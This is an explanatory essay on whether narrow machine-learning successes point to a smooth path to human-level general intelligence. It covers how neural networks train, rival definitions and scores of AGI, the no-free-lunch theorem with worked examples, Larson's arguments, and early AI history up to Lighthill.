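# Does success in narrow machine learning point to a smooth path to human-level general intelligence?

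## Narrow AI, general intelligence and the two meanings of a smooth path

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking. These machines differ enormously in breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write computer code, translate between languages and prove theorems. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list recent feats including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But language models fail at things that most adults find easy. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues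 (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an adapted set of human mental tests, many of them simple. It scored little more than half of the possible marks overall, and zero for storing new information.

Researchers disagree about whether success in narrow machine learning puts the field on a smooth path to machines with the full range of human mental ability. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from writers using the words "narrow", "general" and "smooth" differently.

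### How a neural network learns

Deep Blue played chess using search routines and rules that engineers wrote for that one game. Most AI since about 2012 instead uses neural networks, which learn from examples.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, which may represent the pixels of a picture or pieces of text. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on, until the last layer gives an answer, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Deep learning is the training of networks with many such layers. The idea is old. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that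 it became practical partly because computing power and data had grown.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training then repeats a short loop. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error, or loss, *L*. For a network that predicts words, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next: a *p* of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a *p* of 0.01 costs 4.6. Calculus gives, for every weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly, and the computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

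$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. The network's abilities depend largely on the examples and on what counts as an error, since nothing in the loop is specific to chess or grammar.

In supervised learning, people label the examples by hand, marking one picture as a cat and another as a dog. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, doesn't need these labels because the text already contains the correct answers. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), by a Stanford study panel, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "I really enjoyed reading your". The network should give "book" a higher probability than "coffee", and the next word in the original sentence is the correct answer. Since the text may come from anywhere, one network trains on recipes, case law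 and computer code in a single run.

Reinforcement learning has no right answer to copy. The system acts, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the well-scored actions likelier. In the simplest version each weight moves in proportion to

$$R\,\frac{\partial \log p(a)}{\partial w}$$

where *a* is the action that the network chose and *R* is the reward. Set *R* to 1, put the next word of a human text in place of the network's own action, and the pretraining rule comes back. So pretraining strengthens whatever people wrote, while reinforcement learning strengthens what the network itself tried, according to how it turned out. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, had a single reward, which was winning. Makers of language models use both stages, first pretraining and then reinforcement learning on tasks such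 as programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. Where nobody can cheaply check success, rewards are harder to come by. AI100 noted in 2021 that human programmers usually defined them, one domain at a time.

### Narrow and general

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks well but cannot transfer that ability to other tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the examples of a self-driving car that cannot make a legal chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its camera, and a chess program that cannot find its way to city hall. AlphaGo is also narrow, although it learned much of its skill and, as AI100 notes, the method that produced it was general.

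Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to learn and do the full range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as they do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that an author named Gubrud had already used it. Legg, now at Google DeepMind, co-authored *From AGI to ASI*.

Language models fall between the two definitions. A single model can do many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to call narrow, but most definitions of AGI would still exclude it. The computer scientist Erik Larson, a prominent critic of the smooth-path view, calls such models "Wide AI" in an essay for the online magazine Mind Matters, *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025).

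How far these models are from AGI depends heavily on which definition one uses. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that there is clear evidence that it does. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and consider current models not yet general enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, on the ground that human cognition is itself not general.

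Even a single definition leaves room for very different answers. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests, and give each ability ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, gets 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 57. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four points for working memory and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Adding up the points allows mathematics to make good the missing memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind does not work like that, and recombines the same ten scores with a family of averages:

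$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. The lower *p* goes, the more the weakest abilities drag down the total.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

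(Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the 57% in the original.) The same test results therefore put the same model more than halfway to AGI, a quarter of the way there or still at the start. The 16% is also sensitive to how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a floor of one millionth. A floor a thousand times lower would have halved the result.

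The choice of average also affects how sudden progress looks. Fourati imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in memory storage, where it scores 30% instead of 0%. On the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the ordinary average rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 54%. If AGI means learning and doing the whole range of human tasks, the ordinary average surely overstates how close a system is, since one that cannot retain what it learns fails half of the definition however good it is at mathematics. The harmonic mean gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, so it is no use for measuring progress. The published scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, which are older than the systems behind the 2026 results in mathematics and programming.

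### Sufficiency and gradualness

People who speak of a smooth path usually conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first, sufficiency, is that extending present methods is enough to reach AGI. The second, gradualness, is that ability rises steadily, without long stalls or sudden jumps.

Suppose that the methods of 2026 are sufficient for human-level general intelligence. For eight years the models grow and improve at what they could already do, but none can learn a new job over several months as a trainee does. Then a model ten times larger than the last one can, and within a year it does almost everything that office workers do. In this case the methods are sufficient, but progress is not gradual. An observer in the seventh year would have had quite good reasons to conclude that the methods would not lead to general intelligence.

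Suppose that test scores rise by the same amount every year for twenty years, but only because researchers introduce a new idea every few years, such as a memory that keeps changing after training or a way of learning from a handful of experiments. With only the methods of 2026, scores would have stopped rising by 2030. In this case gradualness holds but sufficiency fails. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil held a similar view in 2005. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he predicted that narrow AI "will continue to become less narrow", and he counted on "the development of new algorithms" to bring this about. One can therefore expect AI to broaden smoothly without believing that current methods are enough.

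The claim that extending present methods is sufficient for AGI needs a limit on what counts as "extending". Without one, any invention could count as an extension, and the claim would be true by definition. Larger networks, more text and more reinforcement learning clearly fall inside the limit. A system that learned by some process other than the gradual correction of weights would fall outside it. A separate memory attached to a language model is hard to place, and two people who agree on every fact about it may still disagree about whether present methods sufficed. Genewein and colleagues call scaling (enlarging models and data while keeping the method much the same) the main driver of the last decade's progress. But they write that it is unclear whether today's paradigm is sufficient for AGI, or whether anyone can extend it that far.

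### What one narrow success can show

One way to read a result like AlphaGo's victory is that the machine has acquired one part of general intelligence, since Go is one of the things people do. Hendrycks and colleagues' ordinary average treats ability this way, as a sum of separate parts. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are too many possible goals and environments to sort and weight without being arbitrary, so no one total is better justified than the others. A sum also leaves out the ability to learn something new. A computer with chess, Go and driving programs is no better placed to learn cookery than a computer with only one of them.

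The victory may instead be evidence about the method. The trained Go player is useless for conversation, but the procedure that trained it might also work on other problems. One can test this by applying the procedure to a new field and counting how much of it people have to rebuild. AI100 reported that AlphaGo's successors relied far less on human games, on features specific to Go, and even on being told the rules, which supports the method. But the strategies they learned still applied to only one game.

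Success on a benchmark may also be irrelevant to general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that a system with enough training data can acquire skill without any general power of reasoning. For example, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models score above the human average on IQ tests. This does not show that AGI has arrived, because the tests at best track a wider ability in people and may not do so in machines. They also caution that a blunder no child would make does not prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, since its strengths and weaknesses need not match ours.

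### The two positions

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Larson claims that success on narrow applications brings us "not one step closer to general intelligence", because general intelligence requires inferences that nobody can program, or get a machine to learn, "with our current knowledge of AI". He allows that a later discovery could make general intelligence possible, but not that further success on narrow applications could.

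Scaling optimists claim that enlarging and extending deep learning has already turned single-task systems into systems that perform many tasks, and that the same process will continue to human level. The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021), a review of Larson's book, links this view to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who favours general methods that improve as data and computing power grow.

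Larson therefore denies sufficiency, and he disagrees with the optimists about whether narrow successes are evidence about the method or irrelevant. In 2021, The Next Web's review listed "holding basic conversations", along with simple household chores, among the challenges that narrow AI technology did not address. Models that learned chiefly by predicting text now hold conversations on almost any subject. Larson answered in 2025 that "broader imitation is not deeper generality", but this answer has content only if some observation could distinguish broader imitation from deeper generality.

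Several kinds of evidence might help to answer the question. Theorems in learning theory bear on whether a successful learner has to be narrow, and therefore on whether machine learning methods are sufficient for general intelligence. The historical record shows what became of earlier successes that people took for first steps towards general intelligence. Scaling experiments measure how much ability improves with more data and computing power, and whether it improves steadily. Transfer studies are the most direct test of whether a method extends, because they measure whether training on one skill improves another. Tests on unfamiliar tasks help to distinguish an ability to learn from skill acquired through training data, and observation of systems at work shows where wide ability breaks down in practice. Expert judgement is also evidence, and experts' earlier forecasts are now old enough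 to check.

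## Learning theory: whether a successful learner must be narrow

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson gives a reason from learning theory to expect machine learning to stay narrow. It relies on inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some patterns over others when many fit the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4 and 8 will probably expect 16 next, but 14 also fits if the rule is to add two, then four, then six. The three numbers can't determine which rule is right, so any program that continues the series needs assumptions that favor one continuation before it starts.

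### Larson's argument from bias

The argument fills pages 28 to 31 of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, at the end of a chapter on Alan Turing. Larson holds that Turing mistook intelligence for the solving of separate problems, an outlook that yields only narrow applications. Turing proposed in 1950 that machines might learn, and Larson accepts that if they could learn to become general, there would be a smooth transition from specific applications to general thinking. He denies that they can, in four steps:

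1. Every learning system needs a bias. Larson cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which he takes to mean that a system without a bias does "no better than chance when applied to arbitrary problems".
2. Human designers fix the bias before learning begins, to suit the task they have in mind.
3. A bias that suits one task makes the system worse at other tasks. Larson writes of an "inverse correlation" that holds even between similar tasks. His example is that a system that learns to play championship Go will not also learn to play championship chess.
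4. Therefore "success and narrowness are two sides of the same coin", which "casts serious doubt on any expectation of a smooth progression" to human-level AI.

The need for a bias is not in dispute. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, call it the central insight in machine learning that no rule for turning data into predictions can succeed in all circumstances. The conclusion that a successful learner must be narrow also requires that being stronger on one task makes a learner weaker on others. Larson supports this claim with the theorem and with examples, such as Facebook's face-recognition software, which has not learned to calculate taxes. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as "other tasks" in the theorem.

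### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the theorem for learning in a series of papers between 1992 and 1996. Schaffer proved a version in 1994 and called it a conservation law. In 1997 Wolpert and Bill Macready proved counterparts for optimisation, the search for the best of many candidate solutions. Only the learning version concerns prediction from examples, so it is the one that bears on Larson's argument.

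Take a finite set of possible inputs, each of which has a yes or a no as its correct label. A problem, *f*, is one complete assignment of labels to inputs, and there are *N* such assignments. Give a learner *A* the correct labels for some of the inputs, and let *L*(*A*, *f*) be the share of the remaining inputs that it then gets wrong. For every learner,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} L(A,f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

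On average over all possible problems, weighted equally, every learner mislabels half of the inputs it has not seen, which is no better than guessing at random. This is because the problems can be paired, for any unseen input, so that the two in each pair differ only in that input's label. Both problems in a pair give the learner the same training data, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right for only one.

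Larson describes a handicap of learners that have no bias, but the theorem covers all learners. A bias spreads a learner's successes unevenly without raising the average. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* comes closer to his wording. It proves that an algorithm with no bias towards a target has the same chance of finding an acceptable model as someone who picks models at random, and that an algorithm's total bias, summed over targets, is zero. A gain in one place therefore always means a loss somewhere else. But a brief from the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor, describes later theorems by which one algorithm can be slightly better than another in most circumstances and far worse in the rest.

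### One bias, several tasks

A small example shows where the losses occur. A program must predict whether a shop is open, given whether it is a weekday and whether it is raining. There are four kinds of day, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of opening. The program is given the answers for a dry weekend day, a wet weekend day and a dry weekday, and must predict whether the shop is open on a wet weekday.

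Suppose the program's bias is the assumption that opening depends on at most one of the two facts. Six of the 16 patterns fit this assumption: always closed, always open, weekdays only, weekends only, dry days only and wet days only. The table covers all eight sets of training data that the program could receive.

| Dry weekend | Wet weekend | Dry weekday | Pattern that fits | Prediction for a wet weekday |
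|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | closed | always closed | closed |
| open | open | open | always open | open |
| closed | closed | open | weekdays only | open |
| open | open | closed | weekends only | closed |
| open | closed | open | dry days only | closed |
| closed | open | closed | wet days only | open |
| closed | open | open | none of the six | open (arbitrary) |
| open | closed | closed | none of the six | closed (arbitrary) |

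Each row covers two of the 16 patterns, one in which the shop is open on wet weekdays and one in which it is closed. The program is right about one of the two in each row, so it gets eight of the 16 right, as the theorem requires. It is right about all six one-fact patterns but only two of the other ten. Its bias makes it wrong about, for example, a market stall that trades only on dry weekdays. On the three known days, the stall looks like a shop that opens every weekday, so the program predicts that it trades in the rain.

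A program that always makes the opposite prediction also scores eight out of 16, but it predicts none of the six one-fact patterns correctly. A program that answers "open" regardless of the data predicts three of them correctly. These programs are equal under the theorem only because it gives every pattern the same weight.

The program's bias helps it on many tasks. The same assumption works for the weekday shop, the weekend shop and the shop that shuts when it rains, and success on one does not reduce success on the others. The effect grows quickly with the size of the problem. With ten yes/no facts there are 1,024 kinds of day and about 10³⁰⁸ possible patterns, of which 22 depend on at most one fact. Five well-chosen examples are enough to tell those 22 apart, so the program can learn any of them and get the remaining 1,019 answers right, even though it fails on almost all of the possible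 patterns.

How well such a learner does in practice depends on which patterns occur. If *P*(*f*) is the probability that the world presents problem *f*, and *a*(*A*, *f*) is the learner's accuracy on it, then

$$\text{accuracy}(A) = \sum_{f} P(f)\,a(A,f)$$

Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) puts the result in much this form, as an inner product of two lists that each have one entry per possible problem. When all 16 shop patterns are equally likely, every learner scores 50%. If the six one-fact patterns share 90% of the probability and the other ten share the rest, the first program scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92%, and the contrary program scores 8%.

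### Whether real problems share a structure

Larson's claim that success on one task reduces success on others would follow if the tasks people care about resembled a random draw from all possible problems, but nobody seems to think they do. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting all problems equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the odds for the next case then stay at fifty-fifty no matter how many examples the learner has seen. They quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which described the equal weighting as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

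Wolpert defended weighting all problems equally. One may prefer another weighting, he wrote, but among all possible weightings as many favour learner *A* over learner *B* as the reverse, so the equal weighting is "the average case". Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the assumption up a level, since it treats all weightings alike, and that whoever makes the assumption has to justify it. They disagree with Wolpert about what can be proved. He held that nobody can show by pure reasoning that a given bias suits the world, much as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. He did not hold that all learners are equally good in practice. An unequal distribution of problems, he wrote, "is why some algorithms tend to perform better than others in the real world". Larson's argument needs a practical trade-off, which Wolpert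 disclaimed. *What are the no free lunch theorems* argues that an AI system needs to work only in the universe that exists.

That still leaves open how much structure real problems have in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none shorter than a list of the results. Because there are few short programs, at most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones.

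Goldblum and colleagues found patterns in the labels of real data by using trained networks to compress them. Anyone who has the inputs can reconstruct the correct labels from the network and a list of corrections to its predictions. If the network and the corrections together take up less space than the plain list of labels, the labels contain a pattern. For most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the saving was large enough to rule out random labels with extremely high confidence.

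The other half of their case concerns the networks. They took a type of network that engineers had designed for photographs and gave it tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, with each column standing in for a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be related, but neighbouring columns in a table needn't be, so the network's design should have helped little. It still generalised from the examples, and its bias towards simple rules accounted for most of its success. They found the same bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, which generated simple number sequences with exponentially higher probability than complicated ones. The bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3, and untrained language models with random weights had it too.

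A formula that Goldblum and colleagues use shows why a preference for simplicity can serve for many subjects at once. With probability 1 − δ,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of examples and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule that the learner has found. (New cases must come from the same source as the examples.) With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits can do at most about six percentage points worse on new cases than on old ones. For a rule of 100,000 bits the margin is 59 points, which guarantees nothing. Neither the number of weights in the network nor the subject of the data appears in the formula. The guarantee is as good for flights as for clicks, provided that a short rule fits. On patternless data no short rule fits, and the error on the examples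 stays high.

The idea of favouring short explanations goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, and Goldblum and colleagues list a 2013 paper by Lattimore and Hutter among the later work based on it. The measurements are good evidence that not every task needs its own bias, but weaker evidence that one bias is enough for everything people do. The data sets come from people who expected to find a pattern in them, and each task involves sorting cases into fixed classes. Even when the margin explains most of a network's accuracy, the network could still be less accurate than one built for the task. Managing a difficult colleague, or working out which experiment to run next, may depend on regularities that are far harder to find in data than those in flight delays.

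### Who supplies the bias

Larson also claims that human designers supply the bias before learning starts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account partly supports him. They regard many standard learning methods as having two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen for the particular problem. The method is generic and is used unchanged across fields. The bias is in the model, which a person usually chooses.

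A computer can make part of that choice. In cross-validation, it trains several candidate models on some of the data and keeps whichever predicts best on the part held back. Comparing more candidates raises the risk of picking one that scored well by luck, but the same kind of formula, with ln *k* in place of *K* ln 2 for *k* candidates, shows that the risk grows slowly. With 10,000 held-back examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a single candidate, 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million. Goldblum and colleagues found in experiments that this kind of selection overfits little even with many candidates, and they conclude that one algorithm can do the choosing that people usually do by hand. The computer can still only choose among candidates that someone has written down, and a good score on held-back data is weak evidence of how a model will do on cases of a new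 kind.

Designers have also been building less bias into their systems over time. As Goldblum and colleagues recount, engineers once chose by hand which features of a picture a program should look for. Networks designed for images then replaced the hand-made features, and one general design, the transformer, has since taken over tasks in vision, language and other fields. Larson himself mentions pretraining as one of the techniques for giving a system its bias, but the system learns that bias, and engineers don't rewrite it for contract law and again for cookery. A pretrained model starts a new task with biases that it learned from an enormous range of text, rather like an educated adult taking up a new subject.

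### Human learners

People need biases too, and Wolpert applies the theorem to them. His 2020 paper treats a scientist who chooses between favourite algorithms as a learning algorithm. Yet one person can learn cooking, driving and algebra. On this view, the narrowness that the theorem imposes is compatible with the whole range of human ability, and a machine could have the same range without violating the theorem.

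Sterkenburg and Grünwald are more careful about applying the theorem to people. They point out that it covers only rules that fix exactly which conclusion follows from which data, and not methods with an irreducibly informal part, such as, perhaps, everyday human reasoning. Larson would welcome this exception. He writes that general intelligence "is not an algorithm running in our heads", since it draws on the culture, history and society in which people think. But if that is why people are general and machines are not, the explanation rests entirely on a separate claim about human thought, not on the theorem. The same is true of his argument that people reason by abduction, inference to a plausible explanation, and that machine learning cannot.

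Dependence on context probably doesn't set people apart either. People's surroundings supply facts, habits and corrections that their brains don't contain. A program can also get such material from documents, other programs or its users. Larson could answer that a person understands this material and a program doesn't, but that is again a claim about understanding, not about bias.

### Go and chess

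Larson's best-known example is the Go system that cannot play chess, but a prominent counterexample appeared before his book did. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting from the rules of each game. It outperformed leading programs in all three. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays Go cannot play chess.

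Whether AlphaZero refutes Larson depends on whether "the system" means the learning algorithm or a trained network. He says that a Go system "has been specifically designed, with a particular bias toward learning the rules of Go". This is false of AlphaZero, whose bias lay in its learning algorithm and network design, which were used for all three games. Its strength at Go also did not come at the expense of chess, as it should have if even similar tasks trade off against each other. The Go network can't play chess because nobody trained it on chess, and Facebook's software can't do taxes for the same reason. In these examples Larson treats a system's training data as if they were its inductive bias, but the theorem concerns only the bias.

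But DeepMind's engineers still had to give AlphaZero the rules of each game and a way of representing the board, and the method as it stood was suited to games in which both players see everything and the rules decide who has won. In a later chapter Larson complains that an earlier DeepMind system "generalizes only across different Atari games", and that engineers must largely redesign learning systems even for similar problems. AlphaZero is good evidence against the complaint about redesign, at least for board games. The complaint about generalization has more force, because one algorithm for three board games is still far from one algorithm for everything that people do. We cannot use the theorem to work out how far the family of tasks extends.

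A person who learns chess after Go remembers both games. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so its success leaves open whether one network could hold both. Large language models store what they learned about law, chemistry and programming in a single set of weights.

### What survives of the argument

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker form of the theorem, which needs no assumption about how likely different problems are. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other learner does well. So no universal learner exists, and a machine with human-level general intelligence would have blind spots. The market stall in the rain is a blind spot for the program that predicts opening hours. This doesn't conflict with AGI as defined here, which has to handle the range of tasks that people do, not every possible task.

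A second limit comes from size. Goldblum and colleagues prove their own version of the theorem, and its core is that a model of limited length cannot account for an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. For random yes/no labels, the average loss on the data is almost certain to be at least about

$$\ln 2\,\left(1 - \frac{K}{n}\right)$$

where *K* is again the model's length in bits and *n* the number of labels. (The full statement has a few small extra terms.) A model that takes up 100,000 bits can therefore remove at most about a tenth of the uncertainty in a million random labels. Another million random labels would have to compete with the first million for the same space.

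Getting better at one thing does mean getting worse at another when a finite system has to store material without a pattern, such as telephone numbers, because each item takes up room and helps with nothing else. When tasks have structure in common, the system needs to store the shared part only once, so learning a second language or a second board game takes less room than learning the first. Every finite system has to specialise to some degree, because it has room for only so many unrelated facts. The degree depends on the size of the system and on how much its tasks share, and neither follows from the theorem.

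People specialise as well. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog, includes in its list of AI heresies the claim that humans "do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs". Larson himself reports, with approval, François Chollet's view that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because every mind depends on its body, its surroundings and its culture. If they are right, the word "general" overstates the abilities of both people and machines. But human-level intelligence would then be easier to reach, since a machine would have to match one specialised kind of mind rather than an unlimited one.

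Generality could still be hard to achieve for reasons that no present theorem captures. The forum essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* grants that the no-free-lunch theorems are uninteresting here, since a mind that does well in almost all environments would be enough. It then raises the possibility that some stronger restriction is true. Individuals, institutions and people with computers all have blind spots. People usually explain these one at a time, by bad incentives or clumsy software, but they might be symptoms of a common difficulty. No one has proved such a theorem, so at present the possibility is only a reason for caution about sufficiency.

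Learning theory doesn't prove the optimists right either. A bias towards simple patterns shows that one method can cover many tasks, but not that the bias of today's networks covers every task a person can learn, or that they could get enough data to learn them all. The theorem also doesn't address whether progress would be gradual. A learner with a suitable bias might improve smoothly as it sees more examples, or make no visible progress until it has enough to identify the right rule.

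### From narrow to wide

Larson's 2025 essay on "Wide AI", in Mind Matters, drops the claim that success on one task means doing worse on others. It mentions neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor learning bias. Larson instead argues that every AI system begins with two engineering moves. Engineers first represent the problem in a form that a computer can handle, such as a tree of chess positions. They then specify a finite series of computing steps that turns the representation into an output. Larson writes that if you cannot represent and specify a problem, you cannot automate it, and "if you can, you've already narrowed it".

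For language models, the representation is a sequence of tokens, the short pieces into which engineers cut text, and the specification is the loop that predicts the next token. Larson calls these models an advance and accepts that they are broad. He attributes their breadth to the scale of the training data and maintains that they have not escaped the two constraints.

That is true, but having one representation and one specification doesn't make a machine narrow. An ordinary laptop also has one representation, strings of zeros and ones, and one specification, the instructions built into its processor, yet it runs chess programs, tax software and language models. How narrow a machine is depends on how much its format can express. A tree of chess positions can express only chess, while text can express most of what people have written down, including programs, proofs and plans, so translating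 a problem into text excludes much less. Text does leave out things that people seldom put into words, such as how much force to use on a stiff door handle. An argument that language models are narrow could start from that gap, though Larson's doesn't.

He also points to invented facts and brittle reasoning as symptoms of the narrowing. These are serious faults, but they show unreliability rather than narrowness. A narrow system can be reliable, as Deep Blue was in hardly ever making an illegal move, and a careless student may make mistakes across a wide range of subjects.

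The change of argument matters more than Larson acknowledges in the essay. In 2021, he argued against a smooth path on the grounds that a learner gets good at one thing by getting worse at the rest. A model that can discuss case law and repair a computer program is a counterexample, and Larson himself calls such a model "Wide AI". His remaining theoretical point, that predicting language is different from understanding it, may well be true but is not a result in learning theory.

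He adds a test, writing that if wide systems were a way out of the "narrowness trap", a path would open up to generalise them and make continuing progress towards AGI. He took GPT-5 as evidence that no such path was opening, so this part of his case now depends on how successive models have performed and on what further scaling achieves.

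## The historical record: earlier successes taken as first steps

Since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly taken a narrow success as a first step toward general intelligence, and most of these cases are now old enough to judge. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, called this inference the fallacy of the first step. He argued that going from being unable to do something to doing it badly is usually a much shorter step than going from doing it badly to doing it well, so a rough early version is little evidence of how near the finished one is.

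### The box in the pen

The example comes from Bar-Hillel's own field, machine translation. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM staged a demonstration in which, according to Asia Times, a computer translated 60 Russian sentences into English, one every six or seven seconds. Research groups then formed across Europe and in the Soviet Union, Japan, China and Mexico, and many of their members thought fully automatic translation was very near.

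In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), Bar-Hillel used arithmetic to explain why the work looked closer to finished than it was. If each of the twenty words in a Russian sentence has two possible English renderings, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible translations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each has cut the million to 3⁴ = 81, ruling out 99.99% of the candidates. But a random pick from those 81 would be right only about once in 81 tries, and the four unsettled words are probably the hard ones. Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the rest, and thought a few per cent could never be done.

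Bar-Hillel's example of a hard word was "pen", in a story where little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A person knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. A computer would need this kind of knowledge about everything a text might mention, and Bar-Hillel dismissed as chimerical the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopedia. He pointed out that people know indefinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs, for example, also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called complete automation "wholly utopian".

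### A hill that never reaches the sky

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, extended the charge from translation to AI as a whole and was still making it in 2012. He compared AI researchers to someone climbing a hill, who has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. His brother Stuart, an engineer, likened their claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert's comparison implies that a method may improve for years and then reach its limit. Stuart's is more pessimistic, because skill at climbing trees is no use for building rockets.

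Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the argument for the age of deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes the mistake as believing that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People who see a machine do something amazing in one area assume that the whole field is that much further along. In her view, as in Dreyfus's, they overlook common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people that lets a person deal with a new situation. Mitchell discusses the fallacy in three short paragraphs and supports her argument mostly with history.

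### Successes that did not extend

By 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had programmed a computer to solve simple puzzles and prove theorems in elementary logic. Simon soon announced that machines could now think, learn and create, and that in the visible future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

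The obstacle was that such programs searched through possibilities, which multiply with each step ahead. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), by the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert, puts the typical number of legal moves at about 30 in chess and 7 in draughts. Looking *n* moves ahead therefore means examining about 30ⁿ sequences in chess or 7ⁿ in draughts. Six moves of chess give some 730 million. Each further move needs a computer 30 times as fast, so a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead. The mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field for the British government in 1973, named this combinatorial explosion as a general cause of its disappointments, and funding fell sharply in Britain and the United States.

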